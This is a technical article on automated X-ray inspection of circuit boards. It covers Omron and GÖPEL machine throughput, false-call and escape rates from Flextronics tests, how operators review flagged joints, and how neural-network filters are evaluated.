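Omron's development of its inline CT machines is the best-documented case of this kind. The VT-X700, released in 2009, took about 70 seconds to inspect one customer's automotive board, but the production line needed 37 seconds or less. Shichiro, who worked on the machines at Omron, writes that many customers therefore used the VT-X700 offline.

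The VT-X700 stopped for every image. Stopping and starting shook the machine, so its designers fixed the delicate X-ray source in place and moved the board and the detector. The detector had to travel around a large circle, which added more time to each field of view.

The VT-X750 moves continuously, which causes less vibration, so Omron could move the source instead of the heavy stage. The circles shrank to about 60% of their former size. Under standard conditions for double-sided boards, the time to image a field fell from 7.7 to 3.2 seconds, and the time for the customer's board fell to 35 seconds.

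Shichiro doesn't give the number of fields, but the time model can estimate it. Let K be all the time that doesn't go into imaging:

- VT-X700: 70 = K + 7.7n
- VT-X750: 35 = K + 3.2n

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one gives 35 = 4.5n, so n is about 7.8 and K is about 10 seconds. The board probably had eight fields, which leaves 8.4 seconds of other time on the old machine and 9.4 seconds on the new one.

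The estimate assumes that both machines used the same number of fields, that K did not change and that the standard imaging times applied to this board. Rounding affects it little. If the original time was between 68 and 72 seconds, the result is 7.3 to 8.2 fields and 9 to 12 seconds of other time.

By the same model, the older VT-X700 was too slow to inspect a whole board on the production line. With a limit of 37 seconds per board and 10 seconds of other time, it could inspect only three fields at 7.7 seconds each, enough to cover a few important packages. At 3.2 seconds per field, the same limit allows eight.

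#### Removing the stops between fields

The VT-X750 still stopped between fields, and it had to speed up before each circle and brake after it. Shichiro's *High-speed Inspection Technology by Continuous Movement between Fields of View* describes a later version, the VT-X750-V3, which speeds up and brakes while travelling from one field to the next. The V3 can also begin a circle at any point, so the software picks the entry point that gives the fastest route.

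Omron compared the two versions on eight fields from a customer's board. Circling time fell by about 30%, and the time spent moving between fields fell by about 40%. The company describes the result as 1.5 times faster, which means a third less time.

Cuts of 30% and 40% average out to a third only if moving between fields took about a third of the combined circling and moving time before the change. If circling took 3.2 seconds per field, moving took about 1.6, or 13 seconds over eight fields. That already exceeds the 10 seconds estimated for K, which suggests that the 35 seconds leaves out loading and unloading, though the inputs are too rounded for a firm conclusion. The 37-second limit appears to use the same measure, so comparing the two would still be fair.

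At 1.5 times the speed, the customer's board would take about 23 seconds on the V3. Omron has not published a measured time for that board.

#### A misprint in the trade press

A notice from Omron (2018) gives the VT-X750's speed as "less than 4 msec" per field of view. This is almost certainly a misprint for 4 seconds, because Omron's technical paper gives 3.2 seconds. According to the notice, the machine can also take up to 512 images of a field, which would require 128,000 images a second if done in 4 milliseconds.

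### What one factory measured

The times above come from the machines' manufacturers. *Improving SMT Yield with AOI and AXI Test Results Analysis*, by Zhao, Yu and colleagues, reports times from a user, the contract manufacturer Flextronics, for networking boards made in Shanghai in 2005 and 2006 and inspected with the 5DX laminography machine. X-ray inspection took much longer than the other steps, so boards piled up in front of the machine.

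The team considered buying another 5DX for each line but judged it too expensive. Instead, they looked at several months of test results and stopped X-raying most parts that had shown no defects. They still X-rayed every BGA regardless of its history, and optical machines continued to inspect all the parts.

| Board | Pins inspected before | Pins inspected after | Time before | Time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
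| A | 94% | 56% | 184 s | 85 s |
| B | 99% | 50% | 226 s | 90 s |
| C | 98% | 54% | 305 s | 80 s |
| D and E (each) | 95% | 51% | 410 s | 206 s |

The inspected share of components fell much further than the share of pins, to between 14% and 18%, because large packages contain most of the pins. Inspection time also fell further than the number of pins. On board C, the machine inspected a little over half as many pins in about a quarter of the time. Based on the model, the likely reason is that removing small parts scattered across the board can eliminate entire fields, while a BGA has hundreds of joints in one or two fields. The number of joints alone is therefore a poor guide to inspection time.

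The data show little sign that more defects got through. The in-circuit test pass rate for C boards was 98.4% before the change and 98.2% after. But this evidence is limited because the factory was also improving its soldering, and in-circuit test can't detect weak joints that still conduct. The team recommended full X-ray coverage for new products until the process was stable.

Agilent later replaced the 5DX with the x6000. I-Connect007 reports a demonstration in which the x6000 inspected a customer's board in just over one minute, compared with about four and a half minutes on the 5DX. That is about four times as fast, but the presenter claimed only a two- to threefold speedup for typical boards.

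### Published times compared

Dividing a board's area by its inspection time gives a rough measure of throughput. The table uses the area of one face, even when the machine inspects both.

| Machine | Board | Coverage | Pixel size | Time | Area per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agilent 5DX | Five networking boards, size not given | 94–99% of pins | Not given | 184–410 s | Unknown |
| Omron VT-X700 | Automotive board, size not given | Not given | Not given | About 70 s | Unknown |
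| Omron VT-X750 (2017) | Same board | Not given | Not given | 35 s | Unknown |
| Omron VT-X750 (later brochure) | 240 × 160 mm, with two BGAs and about 1,500 small parts | Both faces in 3D | 3–30 µm available, setting not given | About 20 s, without loading | 19 cm²/s |
| GÖPEL X Line 3D | 216 × 164 mm panel of four boards, with several BGAs | Full 3D | 6–20 µm available, setting not given | 26 s on average | 14 cm²/s |

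The 20-second figure comes from Omron's *VT-X750 In-line Full Inspection System* (2026). According to a footnote, it applies to an "M size" board with two BGAs of 2,000 to 3,000 pins and excludes loading and unloading. The brochure's example board is 240 by 160 mm, but Omron's engineers have used "M size" for boards of around 200 by 200 mm and for boards of up to 250 by 250 mm. Inspecting a 250 by 250 mm board in 20 seconds would mean covering 31 cm² per second.

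The X Line 3D figure comes from an article in SMT007 Magazine (2018) about Limtronik, a German contract manufacturer that uses the machine. The article doesn't state whether the 26 seconds includes handling. Adding 4 to 12 seconds of handling to Omron's time would lower its rate to 12 to 16 cm² per second, close to GÖPEL's. Both rates are near what customers ask for. Shichiro writes that they now commonly want a 200 by 200 mm board inspected in about 30 seconds or less, which is at least 13 cm² per second.

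Advertised speeds can be much higher than the speed on a real board. Evertiq's *GOEPEL introduces new X-Ray Inspection System* gives 40 cm² per second for the X Line 3D in full 3D. At that rate, the Limtronik panel would take 9 seconds instead of 26. The difference could come from handling, overlapping strips, a finer pixel size or a slower version of the machine, which GÖPEL sells in several speeds.

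Many announcements only compare a machine with the manufacturer's previous model and give no inspection time. Saki (2023) advertises a 50% reduction in cycle time, whereas Omron's "up to 50% faster" means a reduction of up to a third. In June 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TRI launched the TR7600 SV with up to 20% better performance than its predecessor. PCB Directory's *TRI Launches New High Throughput 3D AXI Inspection System* lists pixel sizes of 7 to 25 µm for it but doesn't name a test board. Converting these percentages into seconds requires the earlier time on a particular board.

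GÖPEL electronic's *Next-Generation X-Ray Inspection* (2026) advertises that the company's newest machine, the Multi Line AXI, does CT imaging in less than 2 seconds with 8 µm voxels, presumably for one field. If each pixel of its 6.7-megapixel detector covers an 8 µm square of the board, a field is at most 4.3 cm², or about 21 mm square, so the machine images a little over 2 cm² per second.

This covers far less area than the other figures, but the pixels may be much finer. At 8 µm, a 240 by 160 mm board would need 96 fields and up to 192 seconds of imaging. At 24 µm, each field would be three times as wide, so the same board would need 12 fields and 24 seconds if the time per field stayed the same. The 20 to 26 seconds that Omron and GÖPEL advertise for whole boards are therefore plausible at coarse settings, but a high-resolution scan could take much longer.

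## False calls and missed defects

Fewer images and coarser pixels shorten a scan but give the software less information about each joint, which leads to more false calls, more missed defects or both. Stricter pass/fail limits reduce missed defects but add false calls, so a false-call rate means little without the missed-defect rate measured at the same limits.

### The two rates

Mendez, Shirley and Verma (2002), in *Continuous Improvement Strategies for Automated X-ray Inspection*, define the rates as follows:

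- False-call rate = F / J
- Escape rate = E / D

The false-call rate is the number of good joints that the machine flags per million good joints it inspects, written as ppmJ. The escape rate is the share of the defective joints it inspects that it passes, usually given as a percentage. The count of defective joints generally includes only the kinds of defect that X-ray inspection can detect, so a dead chip doesn't count as an escape.

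Good joints far outnumber defective ones, so the same number of mistakes can produce very different false call and escape rates. If a board has 20,000 joints and two are defective, one false call gives a false call rate of 50 ppmJ, while one escape gives an escape rate of 50%.

The share of flagged joints that are defective depends on how common defects are, as well as on these two rates. Mendez and colleagues reproduce the results file for one board with 7,777 inspected pins. The machine flagged 12 pins, and the operator confirmed only one as defective. The false-call rate was about 1,400 ppmJ, or 0.14%, yet 92% of the flagged pins were good.

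### Why a threshold trades one error for the other

Suppose the software measures the diameter of each solder ball in the layer next to the pad. Good joints average 500 µm and defective joints average 450 µm. Within each group, the measurements follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 µm. The machine flags every joint that measures less than a chosen threshold.

| Threshold | False-call rate | Escape rate | False calls on a board with 20,000 joints |
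|---|---|---|---|
| 475 µm | 6,210 ppmJ | 0.6% | 124 |
| 470 µm | 1,350 ppmJ | 2.3% | 27 |
| 465 µm | 233 ppmJ | 6.7% | 4.7 |
| 460 µm | 32 ppmJ | 16% | 0.6 |
| 456 µm | 5 ppmJ | 27% | 0.1 |

Some good joints measure less than some defective ones, so no threshold separates the two groups completely. Lowering the threshold from 475 to 465 µm removes 96% of the false calls but lets through about eleven times as many defective joints.

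To reduce both errors at once, the factory has to move the curves apart or make them narrower. If the standard deviation fell to 5 µm, a threshold of 475 µm would misjudge fewer than one joint in a million in either group. Sharper images and more repeatable measurements both narrow the curves. Combining several measurements can also help, because a joint that looks normal in one may stand out in another.

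Mendez and colleagues distinguish false calls caused by overlapping measurements from those caused by a badly placed threshold. Overlap is a limit of the equipment, but a programmer can correct a bad threshold using data the factory already has. Mendez and colleagues consider bad thresholds the most common cause of false calls for new users.

In real measurements, defects come in several shapes, each with its own curve, and extreme values are usually more common than a bell curve predicts. The lowest false-call rates in the table would therefore be hard to reach in practice.

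### From joints to boards

A board with N good joints and a false-call rate of f averages N × f false calls. For one of the boards that Mendez and colleagues describe, with 20,744 joints and a rate of 600 ppmJ, this gives about 12.4 false calls.

If errors are independent, the chance that the machine flags nothing on a board without defects is:

P = (1 − f)^N ≈ exp(−N × f)

With 12.4 false calls per board on average, only about four boards in a million would pass without a flag. For 90% of boards with 20,000 joints to pass, the rate has to be:

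f = −ln(0.9) / 20,000 ≈ 0.0000053, or about 5 ppmJ

This is less than a hundredth of 600 ppmJ. In the threshold example, a rate of 5 ppmJ meant missing 27% of the defective joints. A board with 5,000 joints has an easier target of about 21 ppmJ.

The formula fails when false calls occur together, and it can be wrong in either direction. Suppose a machine makes an average of one false call per board:

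- If the errors are independent, 37% of boards pass without a flag.
- If they come in groups of five, for instance because a slightly shifted connector affects five pins at once, 82% of boards pass.
- If the machine flags the same good joint on every board, no boards pass.

The false calls in the results file from Mendez and colleagues were somewhat grouped. The 11 good pins that the machine flagged belonged to nine components, two of which had two flagged pins each. Five of the 11 false calls were for short circuits at through-hole pins, which pass through the board instead of sitting on its surface. One badly placed threshold could have caused several of these calls.

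The number of escapes per board can be calculated in much the same way as the number of false calls, but it also depends on the defect rate. If 100 joints in a million are defective and inspection misses 5% of these, a board with 20,000 joints has an average of 0.1 escapes. About one board in ten leaves inspection with an undetected defect.

### Factory results from 2002

Mendez, Shirley and Verma describe how factories can reduce false calls on X-ray machines they already use. Mendez and Shirley worked for the contract manufacturers Solectron and Celestica, and Verma worked for Teradyne, which sold X-ray machines.

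The board with 20,744 joints measured 17 by 19 inches (43 by 48 cm). Its false-call rate fell from 1,800 per million joints (ppmJ) for the first 50 boards to 600 ppmJ for the last 50, or from about 37 false calls per board to 12. At a factory with several laminography machines, the average rate across all board types fell from about 6,000 to 2,500 ppmJ in six months, based on more than 225,000 boards.

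Both improvements came from the same routine. An operator reviewed each flagged joint and recorded whether it was defective. Software then counted the false calls by package type, and programmers corrected the worst causes. The routine works because false calls tend to recur in the same places. Mendez and colleagues recommend doing it after each of the first three production runs and at regular intervals afterwards.

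However, neither result includes escape rates from before and after the changes. Better-placed thresholds can reduce false calls without missing more defects, but looser thresholds also reduce false calls. The published figures don't show how much each contributed.

Mendez and colleagues also grade factories by their methods and the performance that usually goes with them.

| Grade | How the factory manages false calls | False-call rate | Escape rate |
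|---|---|---|---|
| Best of breed | Software measures the rate continuously and can lock the machine until a programmer acts | Below 1,000 ppmJ, or below 500 for high-volume products | Below 5% |
| Good practice | Programmers watch the rate closely and make frequent corrections on a schedule | 1,500–2,000 ppmJ | 5–10% |
| Entry level | Staff check occasionally and make corrections when they have time | Above 4,000 ppmJ | 10% or more |

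The grades come from the three engineers' experience, and the ranges leave gaps, so the factory that reached 2,500 ppmJ falls between "good practice" and "entry level". Even 500 ppmJ is about a hundred times too high for 90% of 20,000-joint boards to pass without a flag.

A factory's average can also hide large differences between products. In data from more than 67,000 boards at a factory that used the best methods, some inspection programs still had rates above 4,000 ppmJ. Most of these boards were new or were built rarely and in small numbers, so programmers had little data to work with. Mendez and colleagues add that 2D inspection produces fewer false calls than 3D.

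#### Why escape rates are uncertain

A factory can count false calls by reviewing the flagged joints, but it can count missed defects only if something else finds them. Electrical tests miss weak joints that still conduct, and some of the defects they do find may have appeared after the X-ray inspection, during later assembly or handling. X-raying the board again may not help, because parts added since the first inspection may block the view or make the board too tall for the machine.

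An escape rate based on later tests is therefore probably too low, and this applies to the grades above. Operators who see mostly false calls also sometimes dismiss real defects, which adds to the escapes.

One way around the problem is to test the machine on joints that are certain to be bad. Mendez and colleagues recommend printing solder paste on a bare board and melting it without any components. The program should then flag every pad. This doesn't work for BGAs, because the resulting lumps of solder don't resemble an open BGA joint.

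### Flextronics' head-in-pillow tests

Flextronics, the contract manufacturer that had earlier shortened its 5DX inspections, measured escapes (missed defects) on boards with known faults. In *Head in Pillow X-ray Inspection at Flextronics*, Castellanos, Gutierrez and colleagues (2013) used two production boards, each with a 1,017-ball BGA. They first examined the joints with an offline 2D X-ray machine, viewing each joint from all around at a tilt of 55 to 68 degrees. They found 45 head-in-pillow joints on one board and two on the other.

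The team then tested four types of AXI machine at Flextronics factories or a manufacturer's laboratory. They don't name the models. AXI 1 used laminography, and the others used tomosynthesis.

| Machine | Site | Escapes out of 47 | Escape rate | False calls | False-call rate (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXI 1 | 1 | 46 | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| AXI 1 | 2 | 28 | 60% | 12 | 5,900 |
| AXI 1 | 3 | 24 | 51% | 13 | 6,391 |
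| AXI 2 | 1 | 16 | 34% | 3 | 1,475 |
| AXI 3 | 1 | 13 | 28% | 9 | 4,425 |
| AXI 3 | 2 | 7 | 15% | 12 | 5,900 |
| AXI 3 | 3 | 5 | 11% | 7 | 3,441 |
| AXI 3 | 4 | 8 | 17% | 12 | 5,900 |
| AXI 4 | 2 | 2 | 4% | 4 | 1,967 |
| AXI 4 | 3 | 2 | 4% | 1 | 492 |
| AXI 4 | 4 | 1 | 2% | 4 | 1,967 |

AXI 1 made no false calls at site 1, where engineers left the thresholds at their defaults, but it missed nearly every defect. AXI 4 missed the fewest defects at every site, and its false-call rates were among the lowest. Results for the same model varied between sites, partly because engineers chose different thresholds.

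Each false call adds 492 ppm to the false-call rate, because Castellanos and colleagues divide by all 2,034 joints, including the defective ones. With so few joints, the rates are very uncertain. By a standard rule of thumb, if a machine makes no errors in n independent trials, its true error rate is probably below 3/n, with 95% confidence. The two boards had 1,987 good joints, so even zero false calls would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 1,500 ppm.

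The escape rates are uncertain too. Two escapes out of 47 defects are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 15%, and 45 of those defects came from one board. Engineers also knew which joints were defective when they adjusted the thresholds, and some used different thresholds for each board. The results therefore show how well the machines could perform after tuning on these defects, and performance on a new board would probably be worse.

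The definition of an escape also matters with such small numbers. One of the 47 joints had a 9 µm wide crack that none of the four machines detected, so this crack must have been AXI 4's single escape at site 4. If the count excluded it as undetectable by AXI, the machine would have no escapes in 46 defects.

The unusually high number of defects makes the flags look more reliable than they would be in production. At site 3, AXI 4 flagged 46 joints, and 45 were defective. If only 50 joints in a million had the defect and both error rates stayed the same, the machine would flag about 48 defective joints and 503 good ones per million, so only 9% of its flags would be correct.

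#### Changing the thresholds

AXI 1 gave each joint an "outlier" score in two layers, one at the pad and one through the middle of the ball. A score far from zero meant the joint was unusual. Castellanos and colleagues tried three pairs of thresholds on the board with 45 defects.

| Flag if the pad score is below | Or the middle score is above | Detected | Escapes | False calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
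| −6 (default) | 6 (default) | 0 | 45 | 0 |
| −3 | 3 | 18 | 27 | 7 |
| −2.5 | 2 | 29 | 16 | 17 |

Tightening the thresholds from the default values to ±3 added 18 detections and seven false calls, or about 0.4 false calls per added detection. The next step added 11 detections and ten false calls, which raised that ratio to about 0.9.

At the ±3 setting, all 15 joints that the machine flagged in the middle layer were defective. In the pad layer, it flagged three defective joints and seven good ones, and the three most extreme scores all belonged to good joints. On this board, ignoring the pad layer would have removed every false call and lost only three detections.

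The team also improved the results by setting separate thresholds for the BGA's two pad sizes, 19 and 21 thousandths of an inch wide. The original program used one set for both. The change cut AXI 1's escapes on this board from 27 to 15, with false calls unchanged at seven. On AXI 4, it cut false calls from four to one, with escapes unchanged at one. This fits the two-curve picture, because mixing two joint sizes widens the curve for good joints.

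On high-volume lines, Castellanos and colleagues preferred missing some head-in-pillow joints to getting many false calls. AXI 1 could detect one shape of head-in-pillow that the tomosynthesis machines often missed, but it had trouble with another.

#### Repeating the same inspection

The team also inspected both boards nine times on AXI 1 without changing the thresholds.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
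|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escapes, board with 45 defects | 27 | 27 | 28 | 27 | 28 | 27 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| False calls, same board | 10 | 14 | 12 | 11 | 14 | 12 | 13 | 12 | 10 |
| Escapes, board with 2 defects | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| False calls, same board | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 | 7 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 7 |

Total false calls ranged from 16 to 23 (about 7,900 to 11,300 ppm). A difference of that size between two machines could therefore come from variation between runs alone. For the outlier scores and similar measurements, the team estimated that roughly 30% of the variation came from the measuring process, a share they considered borderline.

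Even so, the number of false calls varied less than it would if each run flagged a new random set of good joints. If false calls were independent and averaged 12 per run, their standard deviation would be about 3.5, but on the board with 45 defects it was 1.5. The machine probably flagged many of the same good joints each time. The number of escapes also barely changed, so scanning a board again on the same machine would probably correct few of its errors.

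### Stacked packages

Flextronics later tested a harder case, the package-on-package, in which one chip package sits on another with solder balls between them. *Characterization of Solder Defects in Package on Packages with AXI Systems* (Feng, Geiger and colleagues, 2015) examined the top layer of a stack with three layers of balls. According to an offline 2D X-ray machine, 27 of the 216 balls in that layer were defective.

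AXI 3 missed one defect and made six false calls, while AXI 4 missed two and made ten. AXI 5, which used planar CT, compared the volume of solder near the bottom of each ball with the volume near the top and flagged the ball if the ratio was too high.

| AXI 5 threshold | Escapes out of 27 | False calls | False-call rate (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.30 | 8 | 1 | 4,630 |
| 1.25 | 1 | 4 | 18,519 |
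| 1.20 | 1 | 10 | 46,296 |
| 1.16 | 0 | 25 | 115,741 |

At a threshold of 1.25, AXI 5 had two fewer false calls than AXI 3 and the same number of escapes, a difference too small to rank the machines. Catching the last defective ball added 21 false calls. Feng and colleagues considered three of the four false calls borderline, and the CT image of one of them showed an imperfect joint that the 2D machine had classed as good. Some apparent false calls may therefore be errors in the reference inspection.

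AXI 5 took 16 seconds per field to capture the extra detail with 20 µm voxels, about five times as long as current inline machines, which take about 3 seconds. One of the study's co-authors worked for Saki, which makes X-ray inspection machines.

Feng and colleagues also report that in 2013, Flextronics' machines found at best about half of the open and head-in-pillow joints in the top layer of a package-on-package, with more than 30,000 ppm of false calls. By 2014, the machines missed only 4 to 8% of these defects on three-layer packages, but their false-call rate was still above 20,000 ppm.

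### More recent evidence

No factory appears to have published a ppmJ false-call rate for X-ray inspection in 2025 or 2026. The Flextronics and 2002 figures are therefore historical, and current machines with better detectors and planar CT may do better. More recent publications mostly describe software that rechecks flagged joints, or give percentages without stating what they are percentages of.

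The largest recent dataset, from *Deep learning based solder joint defect detection* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), contains 518,292 images of through-hole joints that an AXI machine had flagged as defective. Specialists confirmed only about 15% of them, so there were nearly six false calls for every real defect. Calculating a false-call rate in ppmJ would also require the number of good joints that the machine inspected. A ratio of about six to one could come from 600 ppmJ of false calls and 100 ppmJ of detected defects, or from ten times as many of both.

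The team, which included researchers at the test-equipment maker Keysight, trained neural networks to recheck these joints. The networks filtered out 73% of the good ones. If the networks kept every defective joint, specialists would see about 1.5 good joints for each defective one.

In practice, such a filter also loses defects. *Deep Learning Based Defect Detection for Solder Joints* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, describes a network with its threshold set to keep 90% of the real defects in one set of boards. The network kept 88% on types of board absent from its training data. If the X-ray machine itself missed 5% of defects, adding a filter that kept 88% of the rest would raise the overall escape rate to about 16%.

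Factories that use optical inspection also have to weigh false calls against missed defects. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI* (2025) uses the term "slip" for a defective board that the second check wrongly clears. It treats a slip as much worse than leaving a good board for a person to review, because a slip affects later production steps, while an unnecessary review leaves the factory no worse off than before.

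Manufacturers' claims are harder to interpret. ViTrox (2024) advertises an AI review feature with false calls below 15%, escapes below 0.1% and "coverage" of up to 80%, but doesn't say what these are percentages of. If the 15% referred to all good joints, a board with 20,000 joints could have up to 3,000 false calls, so it more likely refers to joints that the machine has already flagged. If so, it isn't comparable with a rate in ppmJ.

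Viscom's chief executive, Jesper Lykke, told SMT007 Magazine (2025) that AI makes defect detection easier and more accurate. Datest (2026), which works with Viscom, advertised a webinar by Lykke on reducing false calls, which it said slow production. Both companies have a commercial interest in these claims, and neither source gives an error rate.

Laboratory results can look much better. *3D CT Slice Image-Based Algorithm for Non-Wet Defect Inspection in Solder Joints* (2025) describes a neural network that judges each layer of a CT scan separately. The software rejects a joint if enough of its layers look defective. In tests on semiconductor packages, it found every defect and made no false calls "under optimal settings". This is a best case, like the tuned thresholds at Flextronics, because a factory has to choose its settings before it knows which joints are bad.

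*An industrial X-ray inspection framework for SMT solder bridge detection*, a 2026 preprint, uses images from a production line. Its software locates each BGA and then searches for bridges between the balls, with settings that favour finding every bridge. The preprint reports a high detection rate on new images. It describes bridges as particularly hard to identify because they are small and low in contrast, whereas I-Connect007 calls them easy. A bridge is extra solder between two balls, while head-in-pillow is a thin gap within one joint, so the detection rate for bridges is weak evidence about head-in-pillow.

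Proving very low error rates takes far more data than the Flextronics tests had. By the 3/n rule, a machine would have to inspect about 600,000 good joints without a false call to show that its rate is below 5 ppmJ. That is 30 boards with 20,000 joints each, which a factory could inspect in a day. Showing that escapes are below 0.1% would take about 3,000 known defects without a miss, and the Flextronics tests included only 47.

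## Who reviews the flagged joints

In factories, an operator at a review station usually looks at the X-ray image of each flagged joint and records whether the joint is defective before anyone repairs it. The operator can also correct the machine's diagnosis. In the results file from Mendez and colleagues, the operator confirmed only one of the 12 flags and changed its diagnosis from a short circuit to too little solder.

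Operators can make mistakes in both directions. If they confirm a good joint as defective, someone repairs it needlessly, and Mendez and colleagues cite studies in which repaired joints were often the first to fail. If they dismiss a defective joint, it moves on as though the machine had never flagged it. Suppose the machine misses a share e of the defects and operators dismiss a share r of those it flags:

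Total escape rate = 1 − (1 − e) × (1 − r)

With a machine that misses 5% and operators who dismiss 10%, the total is 14.5%, almost three times the machine's own rate.

Mendez and colleagues recommend tracing each escape to either the inspection program or the operator, because the remedies differ. If a programmer responds to an operator's mistake by tightening the thresholds, the machine flags more good joints and the operator's job gets harder.

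They also argue that false calls cause escapes, because operators who see ten or more false flags for every real defect may start to assume that most flags are false. Operator trust was still a selling point in 2026, when Datest advertised its webinar on false calls by describing operators who roll their eyes at the machine's warnings.

### The experiment with 95 operators

To support this argument, Mendez and colleagues report an experiment in which 95 operators each reviewed 6,000 images from 28 boards. The images included 1,423 true defects. On at least half of the boards, 80% of the operators dismissed at least one true defect.

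This result may be less bad than it sounds, because the experimenters deliberately inflated the numbers of false flags and true defects. Each board had an average of 51 true defects, any of which an operator could mistakenly dismiss. The table shows how often an operator would dismiss at least one defect on a board, assuming that mistakes are independent.

| Share of true defects dismissed | Boards affected, with 51 defects each | Boards affected, with 2 defects each |
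|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 23% | 1% |
| 1.4% | 51% | 3% |
| 5% | 93% | 10% |
| 10% | 99.5% | 19% |

An operator who dismissed only 1.4% of the defects would therefore have reached the 50% mark. The lowest possible figure is 1%, or one mistake on each of 14 boards. The published result gives no upper limit, so we can't use it to set r in the formula above.

The experiment shows that most operators let some defects through when they had thousands of images to review. Mendez and colleagues conclude that false-call rates above 5,000 ppmJ lead to high escape rates, but the experiment doesn't show that the false flags were the cause, because they describe no comparison group that reviewed the same defects among fewer good joints.

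The mix of images also differed from production. The operators saw about three good joints for every defective one, compared with 11 in the results file. If operators dismiss more real defects when defects are rare, the experiment could understate how often they do so in production.

### Training and testing the operators

Mendez and colleagues grade factories on how they prepare their operators. At the lowest grade, new operators learn only by watching a colleague. The best factories keep a library of X-ray images of good and bad joints of every type, and they test each operator at least once a year on joints whose condition the factory already knows. Operators must judge every joint correctly, except marginal ones.

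Such a test can identify an operator who doesn't recognise a type of defect, but it can easily miss rare mistakes. By the 3/n rule, an operator who correctly identifies all 100 defects in a test could still be dismissing up to about 3% of defects. Operators may also concentrate harder during a test than on an ordinary shift.

Factories can also compare operators by the number of false calls each one records. An unusually high number may mean the operator is dismissing real defects.

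Another measure is to limit the flags that reach the operator. Mendez and colleagues suggest locking the machine if a new program averages more than, for example, 2,500 ppmJ of false calls over five boards. This limit still allows 50 false flags on a board with 20,000 joints.

### Learned filters

A newer approach puts a second program between the machine and the operator. This program, a classifier trained on joints people have already reviewed, scores each flagged joint and sends only those above a threshold to the operator. The rest continue to the next test without anyone looking at them.

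Zhang and colleagues developed filters of this kind in 2020 using the 518,292 flagged through-hole joints described earlier. About 15% of those joints were true defects. The X-ray machine had saved images of up to six layers of each joint, along with a box marking its position. Some boxes cut off part of the joint, so one version of the filter analyzed a wider area and used the box only as a hint about which joint to judge.

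The 2020 filter removed 66.51% of the good joints from review, but it also removed 10% of the true defects. At a stricter threshold, it removed 5% of the defects and about 41% of the good joints. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues compared four networks and improved on both results. The table converts the figures to a batch of 1,000 flags, with 150 true defects and 850 good joints.

| Filter | Good joints removed | Defects lost | Flags left to review |
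|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2020, keeping 90% of defects | 565 | 15 | 420 |
| 2020, keeping 95% | about 350 | 7–8 | about 640 |
| 2022, best network at 90% | 623 | 15 | 362 |
| 2022, best network at 95% | 386 | 7–8 | about 607 |
| 2022, best network at 90%, threshold fixed in advance | 696 | 19 | 285 |

The last row is closest to real use because the team set the threshold beforehand, on a separate set of 4,000 joints. The other results use a threshold chosen from the test joints, which requires knowing which of them are defective. In the last row, the network lost 12.5% of the defects on new types of board. Across all four networks, the loss ranged from 11.6% to 14.4%.

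A filter that discards 10% of the defects can reduce total escapes only if operators working without it dismiss more than 10%, because the defects it discards escape even if operators catch all the rest. The 95-operator experiment doesn't establish whether operators dismiss that many. The clearer benefit is that the operator reviews 285 to 640 joints instead of 1,000.

A team including some of the same researchers later tried to make the filter smaller and better at recognising unfamiliar defects. In *Detecting Anomalous Solder Joints in Multi-sliced PCB X-ray Images*, Jayasekara, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used outlier exposure, which trains a network on some kinds of abnormal data so that it can recognise others. Their network kept 85% of the defects and 29% of the good joints. One of the 2022 networks kept 88% of the defects while keeping the same share of good joints, so the new method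 did not clearly reduce the loss of defects. The new network's main advantage was its smaller size, with 70% fewer adjustable values than the methods the team compared it with.

#### Learning from the operators' mistakes

The filters learn what counts as a defect from people's verdicts. For *Enhanced X-Ray Inspection of Solder Joints in SMT Electronics Production* (2020), Schmidt, Thielen and colleagues trained networks on images of a connector from a Siemens factory in Amberg, Germany. An Omron CT machine produced 65 layers of each image, and the team kept only the layer the operator had seen. They took the training labels from the factory's quality database, where the operator's verdict overrules the machine's.

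Schmidt and colleagues report a significant reduction in false calls. But if an operator had wrongly dismissed a defect, the database would list that joint as good. A network trained on this record would learn to dismiss similar joints, and the evaluation would count those dismissals as correct.

Scoring a filter against operators' decisions can make it look better than it is. Suppose 100 flagged joints are defective and operators confirm 90 of them. A filter that keeps 81 of those 90 would be reported as keeping 90% of defects. If it also removes the ten that the operators wrongly dismissed, it has kept only 81% of the real defects. An independent check, such as cutting through a sample of joints and examining them under a microscope, would reveal the difference.

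### Why a good test result may not last

A filter can also pass its evaluation and then fail in production. *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, by two Siemens researchers, shows this with solder joint measurements from optical inspection rather than X-ray images. About 99% of the flags were false calls. Before they began, the researchers decided that the filter had to remove at least 40% of the false calls and let through no more than 1% of the true defects.

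They split the data by date and used the first half to build and test the filters in the usual way, with test joints picked at random from that half. They then ran the filters on the second half in chronological order, as if a factory had installed them. Two types of filter met both targets in the initial test. Both were random forests, which combine the votes of many simple decision trees.

| Filter | Defects lost, initial test | False calls removed, initial test | Defects lost, later data | False calls removed, later data |
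|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced random forest | 0.8% | 80% | 5–9% | 42–78% |
| Standard random forest | 1.0% | 90% | 10–15% | 40–76% |

The later columns give the range over five consecutive periods. Both filters exceeded the 1% limit in all five periods, probably because production had changed. When the researchers plotted the data, they found groups of similar joints that appeared only at certain times. A random split hides this problem because it puts joints from every group into both the training and test data.

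Zhang and colleagues split their X-ray data by board type. The split is a good test of how a filter handles a new design, but it doesn't measure how the filter's performance changes over months of production.

The Siemens researchers identify several other common weaknesses in how people evaluate these filters:

- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, can be misleading. A program that dismissed every flag was 99.2% accurate on their data and found no defects.
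- Some studies choose the threshold after seeing the answers. With the ideal threshold, one of the Siemens filters could have removed about 92% of the false calls within the 1% limit. With a threshold fixed in advance, it removed 60% on average and lost 1.5% of the defects.
- Many studies train a filter only once. The Siemens researchers trained each filter ten times with different random starting points, and the results varied widely.
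- Few studies publish their data and code or define success in advance, so other people can't easily check the result.

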